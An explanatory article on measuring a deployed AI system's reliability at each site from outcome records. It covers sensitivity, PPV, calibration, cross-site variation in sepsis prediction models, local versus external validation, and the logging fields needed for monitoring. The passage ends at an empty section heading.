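# Monitoring a deployed AI system's reliability at each site from outcome records

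## What local reliability monitoring is

Local reliability monitoring means measuring how often an AI system is right at one site, using that site's own records of the system's outputs and what happened afterwards. In an invented example, a hospital runs a system that computes a risk score for every inpatient and alerts ward staff when a patient seems likely to deteriorate. The hospital has 1,000 inpatient stays a month. The patient deteriorates in 40 of them, and each of these is an event, which is a case where what the system looks for occurs. The system raises 100 alerts, at most one per stay, and 24 of them are correct. The other 76 alerts are false, 16 events are missed, and the remaining 884 stays have neither an alert nor an event.

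| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| No alert | 16 | 884 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

A site is one place where the system is used, with its own users, cases and data. It can be a hospital, a clinic or a company department. The same calculations apply to a system that flags suspicious invoices, but most of the published evidence comes from medicine.

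### The basic measures

Sensitivity is the share of events that the system flags, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged, 884 of 960, or 92%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are events, 24 of 100, or 24%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that sensitivity and specificity are calculated among cases with the same outcome, while PPV is calculated among flagged cases. Nobody knows the outcome when the alert sounds, so a nurse deciding whether to hurry to a bedside needs the PPV, which is about one in four. A manager who wants to know how many deteriorating patients the system misses needs the sensitivity, which here means 16 of 40 are missed.

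Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly, is a poor guide when events are rare. The ward alert correctly classifies 24 events and 884 non-events, for an accuracy of 90.8%. A system that never raised an alert would have an accuracy of 96%.

All these figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. If the hospital lowers it, the system catches more events and raises more false alerts. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should reflect the consequences of each kind of error, not a statistical optimum. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Two hospitals could therefore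 run the same model on similar patients and measure very different sensitivities without either making a mistake.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The ward's month contains 40 × 960 = 38,400 such pairs. In 24 × 884 = 21,216 of them, the event drew an alert and the non-event did not, so the event had the higher score. In 16 × 76 = 1,216 pairs, the reverse was true. In the remaining 15,968 pairs, both cases fell on the same side of the threshold, so we can't tell from the counts which scored higher. The AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.97, and a hospital that stores only its alerts and discards the scores cannot narrow that range.

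Measuring calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, also requires the stored scores. The simplest check divides the number of events that occurred by the number predicted, which is the sum of the model's probabilities. If the ward's 1,000 probabilities added up to 50 and 40 patients deteriorated, the ratio would be 40/50 = 0.8, and the system would be overstating risk on average. A finer check groups cases by predicted risk. For example, about 10% of the patients given a risk near 10% should have deteriorated.

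A system can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Among 894 women with ovarian tumours, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. AUROC does not measure this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

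Some systems give no score. When an assistant answers staff questions in free text, reviewers can still mark each answer right or wrong and use the share of right answers as the estimate. AUROC and calibration cannot be calculated unless the system attaches a probability to its answers.

### The reliability profile

A site can record these results in a reliability profile, a dated statement of how often one model version is right on each kind of case at that site, with the uncertainty. The ward alert's profile would list the hospital, month, version and threshold. It would also include a sensitivity of 60% (24 of 40 events, with a 95% interval from 45% to 74%) and a PPV of 24% (24 of 100 alerts, 17% to 33%). The intervals, calculated here by Wilson's method, are the ranges of true rates reasonably compatible with the counts. They are wide, so one month of data cannot distinguish a system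 that misses about a quarter of events from one that misses just over half.

Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, propose a document of this kind for radiology departments. They compare it to an antibiogram, the table in which a hospital records which antibiotics work against its own bacteria. Doctors do not assume that another hospital's table holds for their patients. The profile would break down sensitivity, PPV and the other measures by scanner, imaging protocol, care setting and patient group. It would also record the threshold, the volume of alerts and the standard for judging whether the system was right. The article is an opinion piece and does not test the profile in a trial. Awais and Rehman acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because laboratories test bacteria by standardised methods, whereas a profile depends on reference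 outcomes, the results that a site accepts as correct when it scores the system. These can be late, subjective or inconsistently recorded, which would make the profile less reliable.

A reliability figure has to name a site, a period and a version because it has no definite meaning without a time interval and conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts an international standard's definition, under which an item is reliable if it performs as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions".

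The site matters even if the model has the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere. If the ward alert moved to a hospital where only 10 stays in 1,000 end in deterioration, it would raise 6 correct alerts and about 78 false ones per 1,000 stays. Its PPV would fall from 24% to 7%, so staff could expect about one alert in fourteen to be real, rather than one in four. In practice, sensitivity and specificity usually vary between sites too, because sites differ in much more than their event rates.

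The period matters because hospitals and patients change while the model stays the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted a death rate of 5.6%, compared with an observed rate of 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, nearly three times the observed rate of 2.8%. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 over those years, with no steady decline. A surgeon relying on an early profile would have kept trusting the model's probabilities after they had become much too high.

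Suppose the ward alert's vendor installs an update halfway through the month. The old version flags 18 of the first 20 events, and the new one flags 6 of the next 20. Together they flag 24 of 40, the same 60% as before, but that rate describes neither version. The site can separate the two only if the log records which version produced each output.

### Testing before release and counting incidents

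Developers test systems before release, and a careful site also carries out local validation, measuring the system's performance on its own cases before it lets anyone rely on the output. Unlike monitoring, these tests can expose a fault before it affects anybody, but they describe performance only under the conditions of the test. In a NIST report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that most testing before release takes place in controlled settings, which leave out much of the variety of real use, and that many AI systems can respond differently to the same input. Van Calster and colleagues call a single validation study "only a snapshot". Local validation shows how the system performs at the site where it will be used, but only at the time of the test.

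Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation and compared their performance after deployment with their validation results. The study excluded systems that were retrained or had their thresholds changed, so any deterioration had to come from the surroundings. None of the four held its earlier performance steadily. Calibration drifted in all of them, often before any detectable change in how they ranked patients. The study shows that an unaltered model that passed its tests can still become less reliable, though four anonymous systems from a single organisation cannot establish how common this is. The warning also came late because the outcomes it relied on arrived late. *Evidence sufficiency assessment* reaches a similar conclusion for newer systems that conduct whole consultations.

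*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) concludes that certification before launch cannot replace error monitoring afterwards, and that one hospital cannot simply adopt another's thresholds.

Only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

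Many organisations collect incident reports, but these cover only harm that somebody noticed and chose to report. On the invented ward, the 16 missed events might lead to two reports in a month and the 76 false alerts to none. A system that missed only 2 patients could also lead to two reports, and the reports would not show that there were 40 events in total.

The main American collection of such reports, the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* database, has the same gap. The FDA warns that the reports alone cannot establish how often a problem occurs, whether it is becoming more frequent or whether one device is worse than another. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices and found that every one lacked the location of the event, which rules out analysis by site. Fewer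 than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, and the researchers caution that the manufacturers of those devices may simply be more diligent about reporting.

Some failures can be seen only across a group of cases, not in a single report. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily failed, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But Babic and colleagues point out that if it estimates an 80% chance for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the device looks miscalibrated.

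An absence of reports also doesn't show that a device is reliable. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the FDA database and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found nothing on 826 of them, yet 22 of those 826 had a recall, just over half of the 43 recalls in the study. Of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, 8 had a recall, so reports are a good reason to investigate a device, even though they are a poor way to estimate its error rate.

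### Where the subject sits within AI monitoring

Rao and colleagues give the broadest current definition of post-deployment monitoring. The post-deployment period begins when a system enters "at least partial working operation". They define monitoring as "any type of measurement", continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. They drew on three workshops and 87 papers to divide the field into six categories, which the ward alert can illustrate.

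| Category | What it measures | On the invented ward |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | The share of events that draw an alert |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Delays and outages in delivering alerts |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether nurses understand the alerts |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Whether an outsider could alter the inputs |
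| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether the hospital keeps the required records |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects | Changes in nursing work across a health service |

Local reliability monitoring is the part of functionality monitoring in which a later outcome can prove an output right or wrong. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between categories are not strict. If a network fault delays alerts until after patients have deteriorated, the hospital will see the system's sensitivity fall, although the cause is operational. Outcome records can establish that the system has become less reliable in use, but finding out why often takes evidence from the other categories. Practitioners at the workshops said the barriers to functionality monitoring included missing reference outcomes and difficulty detecting deterioration.

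The site first logs each output as the system produces it. For example, the imaging platform in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) stores the inputs, output, time, model version and clinician's interaction for every case. Once the outcome is known, the site joins it to the logged output to form an outcome record. It uses many such records to estimate sensitivity, PPV and the other measures. It then tests whether a change, such as from 24 flagged events out of 40 to 18 out of 40, is larger than chance would readily produce. Finally, someone with the authority decides whether to keep the system running, change its threshold, restrict its use or switch it off.

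## How much the same system varies between sites

Some of the best evidence on variation between sites concerns the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert built into the electronic records software that Epic Systems sells to American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save lives. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Epic released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and that more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

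### Version 2 at four health systems

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed version 2 through 227,091 encounters (emergency department visits or hospital stays) at four US health systems, starting as soon as each had switched it on. The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one academic hospital that takes complex cases. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed a large safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance.

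The researchers used the same definition of sepsis at every site. It required both suspected infection, meaning a culture order and repeated antibiotics, and worsening organ function. They counted only scores from before the patient met that definition. At each site, they found the score threshold that flagged 60% of septic encounters and calculated specificity and PPV at that threshold.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
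|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

Chance explains very little of the variation in AUROC between sites. Each site had at least 1,345 septic encounters, and the 95% interval around each AUROC extends about 0.01 either way.

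A patient with a score of 20 would have been above the threshold at Michigan and below it at the other three sites. Although every site had tuned the model on its own past patients before using it, a given score evidently did not mean the same thing everywhere. A hospital that copies another's threshold may therefore get a very different sensitivity. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of septic patients, and possibly far fewer.

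The table also excludes patients who became septic in the first hour before the laboratory had returned a complete blood count, because version 2's score is unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of septic encounters at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% at both sites to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Hospitals differ in how quickly they draw and process blood, and this can change how well the same model performs.

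Wong and colleagues suggest that version 2 is better at detecting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops during a stay. The AUROC was higher at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department. But those two sites also had lower rates of sepsis and shorter stays, while Michigan and Oregon treated more complex patients. Because these differences occur together across only four sites, the study cannot show which matters most. A hospital with complex patients whose sepsis mostly begins in the emergency department therefore can't use these results to predict whether its AUROC would be closer to that of Emory and MetroHealth or that of Michigan and Oregon.

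### How the event rate changes PPV

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and the highest specificity, yet its PPV was lower than Oregon's. Sepsis was less than a third as common there, and the formula for PPV includes the event rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × event rate) ÷ [sensitivity × event rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − event rate)]

The numerator is the share of all cases that are correct alerts, and the denominator adds the share that are false alerts. The next table repeats the earlier ward alert calculation for more event rates, with the same sensitivity and specificity.

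| Events per 1,000 stays | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 78 | 7% |
| 20 | 12 | 78 | 13% |
| 40 | 24 | 76 | 24% |
| 80 | 48 | 73 | 40% |

The number of false alerts barely changes, because the great majority of patients don't have the event at any of these rates. The number of correct alerts rises in proportion to the number of events.

The formula can also separate the effect of the event rate from that of the model in the Epic study. If MetroHealth had kept its sensitivity and specificity but had Oregon's rate of sepsis, its PPV would have been about 50% instead of 20%. The same change would have raised Michigan's PPV only from 13% to 19%, still short of Oregon's 26%. So the event rate accounts for roughly half of the gap between Michigan and Oregon, and Michigan's lower specificity accounts for the rest.

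### Version 1 and the average site

Version 1 performed worse. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. About 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis.

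Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a sepsis event. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. Two parties can therefore publish different AUROCs for the same model, both correctly calculated, because they define sepsis differently.

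A later study covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients. If so, a high rate of sepsis raises PPV through the formula above, but it also tends to come with patients whom the model ranks less well, which lowers PPV. A hospital cannot work out its own PPV from its event rate and another hospital's specificity.

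In the 2026 study, version 1 ran silently alongside version 2. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems. Version 2 did better at every site, and the gap between the best and worst sites fell from 0.19 to 0.10. Epic also changed the algorithm when it introduced local tuning, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from tuning.

Researchers at Northwell Health have since pooled the published tests of Epic's prediction tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026). The review covered 22 studies at 34 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, which is a fair reason not to judge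 version 2 by that average.

The average has another weakness, which would remain even if every study had tested the latest version. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a system wants to know how it will perform there, and the sites in the review differed widely. The usual 95% confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average. To describe the next site, researchers need a prediction interval, which in its simplest form is:

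average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and τ is the standard deviation of true performance between sites. The multiplier t is about 2 when there are many sites and larger when there are few. A confidence interval for the average leaves out τ². Studying more sites shrinks SE towards zero but does not shrink τ, because adding hospitals to a study does not make them more alike.

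Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19. Across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, its average AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration was even less predictable. On average, 0.65 deaths occurred for each death the model predicted, with a prediction interval from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital relying only on the average would expect the model to overstate risk, but could see nearly twice as many deaths as predicted.

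The same calculation for version 2 of the Epic model gives an average AUROC of 0.88 across the four health systems, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 0.93. For a fifth health system, the prediction interval runs from 0.62 to 0.97, so data from four sites support little more than a prediction that the model will do better than chance there. The calculation uses log-odds, which keep the limits below 1, and it treats the four as a random sample of health systems, which they are not.

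### Sepsis models in Berlin and Ohio

Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin found a steeper fall when they moved a model between countries. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), they applied a neural network trained on American intensive care records, without retraining it, to 40,132 admissions to their own intensive care units (the BerlinICU dataset). Every hour, the model estimated the risk that sepsis would begin within the next six hours. Its AUROC was 0.84 on American test data and 0.67 in Berlin. At a threshold that caught 80% of cases, it would have raised 0.25 alarms per hour for each non-septic patient in the American data and 0.55 in Berlin, before any suppression of repeated alarms.

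Differences in the records rather than the patients may explain some of this fall. The Berlin data contained no microbiology results, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics. The model also used missing measurements as an input, and which measurements are missing can reflect how a hospital orders tests.

The size of the gap also depends on which hours are counted. The American figure of 0.84 included the last hours before non-septic patients left intensive care, when they were usually stable and easy to recognise as low-risk. When the researchers cut those patients' records at times matched to the onset of sepsis in other patients, the gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.11. In earlier work, the group had found falls of 0.07 to 0.10 on three other datasets, two European and one American. Berlin therefore looks less exceptional than it did from the headline figures,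 although a loss of about 0.1 is still large.

Sepsis Watch, a model built at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, performed much better at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four Summa Health emergency departments in Ohio. The AUROC stayed between 0.906 and 0.960. Two earlier tests at Duke had given 0.88 and 0.94, so there was no obvious drop in performance at the Ohio sites. The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, also reports what staff at each department could have expected from the alerts.

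| Emergency department | AUROC | Encounters with sepsis | PPV at 60% sensitivity | Sensitivity at 20% PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.919 | 3.8% | 24% | 76% |
| Barberton | 0.906 | 3.7% | 23% | 71% |
| Green | 0.960 | 1.0% | 16% | 27% |
| Wadsworth | 0.928 | 1.9% | 20% | 61% |

Green had the highest AUROC and the lowest PPV. If Summa Health had required one alert in five to be correct, the model would have caught about three-quarters of septic patients at Akron City and about a quarter at Green. Green had only 240 septic encounters in two years, so its figures are less certain than Akron City's, but its low event rate would be enough to produce a difference in this direction. A stable AUROC means the model ranks patients about equally well across sites, but it doesn't determine how many alerts will be false.

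The thresholds transferred better than Epic's. With a single cut-off of 0.6 on the model's 0-to-1 scale, sensitivity ranged from 82% to 91% across the four departments, and PPV ranged from 13% to 20%.

The two studies tested the models on different tasks, so they don't establish that Sepsis Watch is the more portable model. Valan and colleagues tested Sepsis Watch in four departments of one health system, which probably share more routines than four health systems in different states. They looked only at the first 36 hours after a patient reached the emergency department, whereas the Epic study covered whole hospital stays. The Epic model's AUROC was also at least 0.90 at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department. The studies also defined sepsis differently, and several of the researchers who tested Sepsis Watch work at Duke, where it was built. A fair comparison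 would run both models on the same patients, which Valan and colleagues acknowledge they did not do.

The evidence on why performance varies is better outside sepsis. One reason is that patients who resemble each other are harder for a model to rank. In a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models, cited by Van Calster and colleagues, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, so the narrower range of patients in the new data explained about a third of the fall.

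A model can also learn the routines of the hospitals that supplied its training data. One neural network detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other personal characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Much of the network's apparent skill had come from clues about how the hospital handled suspected fractures, and another hospital may handle them differently. Departments within one hospital can differ too, as *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found for sepsis.

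### Whether local validation should replace external validation

External validation means testing a model on patients from a different place or period than the ones its developers used. Researchers have long treated it as the main test of whether a model is ready for use. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that it cannot serve as that test. Researchers often choose datasets for their availability rather than for how well they represent the hospitals that will use the model. A company may then sell the model to hospitals very different from the few in the test.

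They also say that some models should not be expected to work everywhere. A model that predicts readmission to hospital uses information about how the hospital delivers care as well as about the patient's body. If it worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how that was possible. In their view, Epic already conceded this point when it decided to tune its sepsis model to each hospital.

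Youssef and colleagues propose instead that each site validate the model before using it and repeat the validation at intervals. The site first tests the model on its historical records, then moves to silent running, where the model processes live cases without showing staff the output, and uses the results to tune the model. Software companies already work this way with their own models. Youssef and colleagues add that a hospital can learn how its staff respond to the output only by testing locally, since two teams may respond differently to the same alert.

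The article is a two-page letter that makes an argument and reports no new data. The later Epic results support its central claim, because four health systems using the same tuned product got PPVs from 13% to 26%, and Michigan could not have predicted its own PPV from an external study. The results give less support for relying on tuning, since large differences remained after it. The proposal would also be demanding for hospitals, because Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without any validation of their own.

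Van Calster and colleagues make similar observations but reach a different recommendation. They argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. They see no scientific basis for declaring a model valid once its AUROC passes a threshold such as 0.7 or 0.8. They want more external validation, across many sites, so that researchers can measure how much performance varies instead of passing or failing the model.

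Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, make the fullest case for external validation, though they do not respond to Youssef and colleagues by name. They accept that validation never ends, but they worry that most models are never independently tested and that some enter routine care, with insurers paying for them, after little more than technical checks. Without published validations, nobody can compare competing models or write a systematic review, and clinical guideline bodies have no evidence on which to base recommendations. Mansmann and Ön want those bodies to require external validation, followed by studies of whether patients benefit.

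Mansmann and Ön give the example of PHREND, certified software that suggests which drug a patient with multiple sclerosis should switch to. With other researchers, they built a model by the same method and got similar predictions on a large French dataset. This does not show that patients do better when their doctors follow PHREND's suggestions. Mansmann and Ön calculate that a trial would need 1,380 patients in each group and about four years to detect a rise in treatment success from 65% to 70%. Few hospitals could run such a trial alone, so local validation cannot replace this kind of evidence.

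Other researchers take positions in between. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool that will be used outside the place where it was developed, and recommends repeating it as populations and care change. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that journals that insist on external validation may encourage meaningless studies on small or unrepresentative samples. An immediate external validation may not be necessary if the original data were large and representative of the intended patients, and the developers tested the model properly on them.

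The case for adding local validation to external validation is stronger than the case for replacing external validation with it. In the 2021 Michigan study, for example, researchers carried out a local validation by testing another organisation's model on their own hospital's patients. By publishing the result, they also warned hundreds of other hospitals that had not made the measurement themselves. More results of this kind would make prediction intervals more useful, provided the sites defined the event in the same way. If 40 health systems had tested version 2 and found the same average and spread as the first four, the interval for the next health system would narrow from 0.62–0.97 to 0.75–0.94.

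## Recording predictions and linking them to outcomes

A site's outcome records have to cover every case the system assessed, including those that triggered no alert. Medicine has no widely adopted format for such records. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called MedLog, which draws on the protocol computers use to log system events.

Each time a model runs, MedLog creates a record with an identifier. The first message contains the time, the model version, the inputs, the patient and the person or program that called the model. Later messages use the same identifier to add the output, the user's response and, perhaps weeks later, the outcome. If the model fails before it produces an output, the record still exists, so the site can count the failure.

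### The fields in a usable record

For reliability monitoring, a log needs at least these fields.

| Field | What the site cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Reference to the case and its inputs | Find the right outcome, or check whether the system had wrong or outdated data |
| Output and score | Count correct and false alerts, try another threshold, or measure AUROC and calibration |
| Time of the output | Tell whether an alert came before the event, and how long before |
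| Model version | Separate one version's results from another's |
| Threshold | Tell whether extra alerts came from sicker patients or from a changed setting |
| Whether anyone saw the output, and when | Separate silent running from live use, or an independent judgement from one the output may have influenced |
| What that person did | Separate alerts that staff acted on from alerts they ignored |
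| Outcome, its date and its source | Calculate sensitivity or PPV, or tell a patient who stayed well from one nobody has checked yet |

The version field should cover more than the model's name. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists other parts that can alter the output, including the code that prepares the data, the mapping of inputs and the software the model depends on. A hospital that replaces its laboratory system could change the model's output even if the model itself stays the same.

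Storing inputs with their times revealed a problem with BEACON, a model that warns of organ failure in intensive care, when MedLog recorded it at the University Hospital of Bern. Noori and colleagues looked at predictions made within eight hours before a patient's circulation failed. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last blood lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors order tests when they are worried, and the model had apparently learned to associate the lack of a recent test with lower risk. A nurse could easily mistake the falling score for an improvement in the patient. Earlier testing had found only a minor effect because it left out the times at which measurements were missing.

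The site also has to join each output to the right outcome. Suppose a patient has two stays on the ward in one month, triggers an alert during the first and deteriorates during the second. If the hospital joins its records by patient number alone, it will count a false alert as correct. Ranjbar and Ravn, in *Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Hospitals* (2024), assessed a large Norwegian hospital against an international standard for managing AI. They warn that most hospitals run many separate IT systems, which can prevent whoever monitors the model from getting the outcome data. MedLog lets a site record how strong each link is, since a doctor's confirmation that an outcome belongs to an alert is better evidence than the outcome occurring soon after the alert.

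### Counting patients or counting predictions

The ward alert sounds at most once per stay, so its PPV is the same whether the hospital counts stays or alerts. Many real systems rescore patients every few minutes. Suppose the ward system could repeat its alerts and issued 300 during the 100 flagged stays, 30 of them in the eight hours before a patient deteriorated. The PPV would be 24% per stay and 10% per alert.

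Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They used 31,951 hospitalisations, 1,049 of them with sepsis, at Tufts Medicine's three hospitals near Boston, where the model was running silently.

In the patient-level analysis, each hospitalisation contributed one score. For patients with sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. In the prediction-level analysis, they started two hours after admission. Every hour from then on, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. A score of 25 or more counted as an alert in both analyses.

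| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

The patient-level method makes the model look better because it uses the time sepsis began to choose which score to count. If a patient sets off a false alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, Monday's alert isn't counted. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off false alerts, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Staff who receive an alert don't know whether the patient will develop sepsis, so the prediction-level PPV is closer to their experience.

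Hospitals often mute repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think muting after early false alerts probably silenced later alerts that would have come at the right time.

The gap between per-patient and per-prediction AUROCs is usually smaller than at Tufts. In Wong and colleagues' study of four health systems, version 2 had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 per patient and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction, with a 12-hour window instead of an eight-hour one. Tufts ran the model without tuning it to local patients, which may account for part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also acknowledge that per-prediction results depend on the chosen windows.

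A hospital can use different units of analysis for different purposes. Sensitivity per patient measures the share of patients with sepsis who had a timely alert, and PPV per alert shows how often staff respond to false alerts. The hospital can calculate both if it stores every score with its time, but if it keeps only each patient's highest score, it can't do the hourly analysis or simulate muting.

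### Defining the event

The definition of the event can change the results as much as the unit does. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one locally trained copy of the same Epic model against three definitions of sepsis. They used data from 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in New England, again during silent running.

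Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, the definition the model was trained on. Hospital quality reporting in the US is based on SEP-1. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is used for public health surveillance and requires more sustained antibiotic treatment. The PPVs and warning times below are for thresholds chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity.

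| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

If Mass General Brigham had used ASE in one reliability profile and SEP-1 in the next, the AUROC would have risen from 0.85 to 0.94 with the same model and patients. The PPV was highest under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients met that definition. The warning times differed partly because each definition sets the onset of sepsis at a different time.

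A site that wants to know whether doctors learn anything new from the model needs the times of their orders as well as the time of the outcome. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75. Leaving out scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not cause a similar drop.

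None of the three definitions is correct for every purpose. A site should choose the one closest to the condition its staff would treat, record it in the reliability profile and keep the underlying data so that it can rescore old cases if the definition changes. It should also check the code that applies the definition. Dutta and colleagues did this by reviewing 35 patient records, which is enough to catch a gross error but not a rare one.

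The same difficulty affects systems that look for the absence of disease. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that radiologists have no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray. An old, harmless scar may count as normal in one study and abnormal in another, so an AI system that clears the X-ray would be correct only in the first.

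### Where reference outcomes come from

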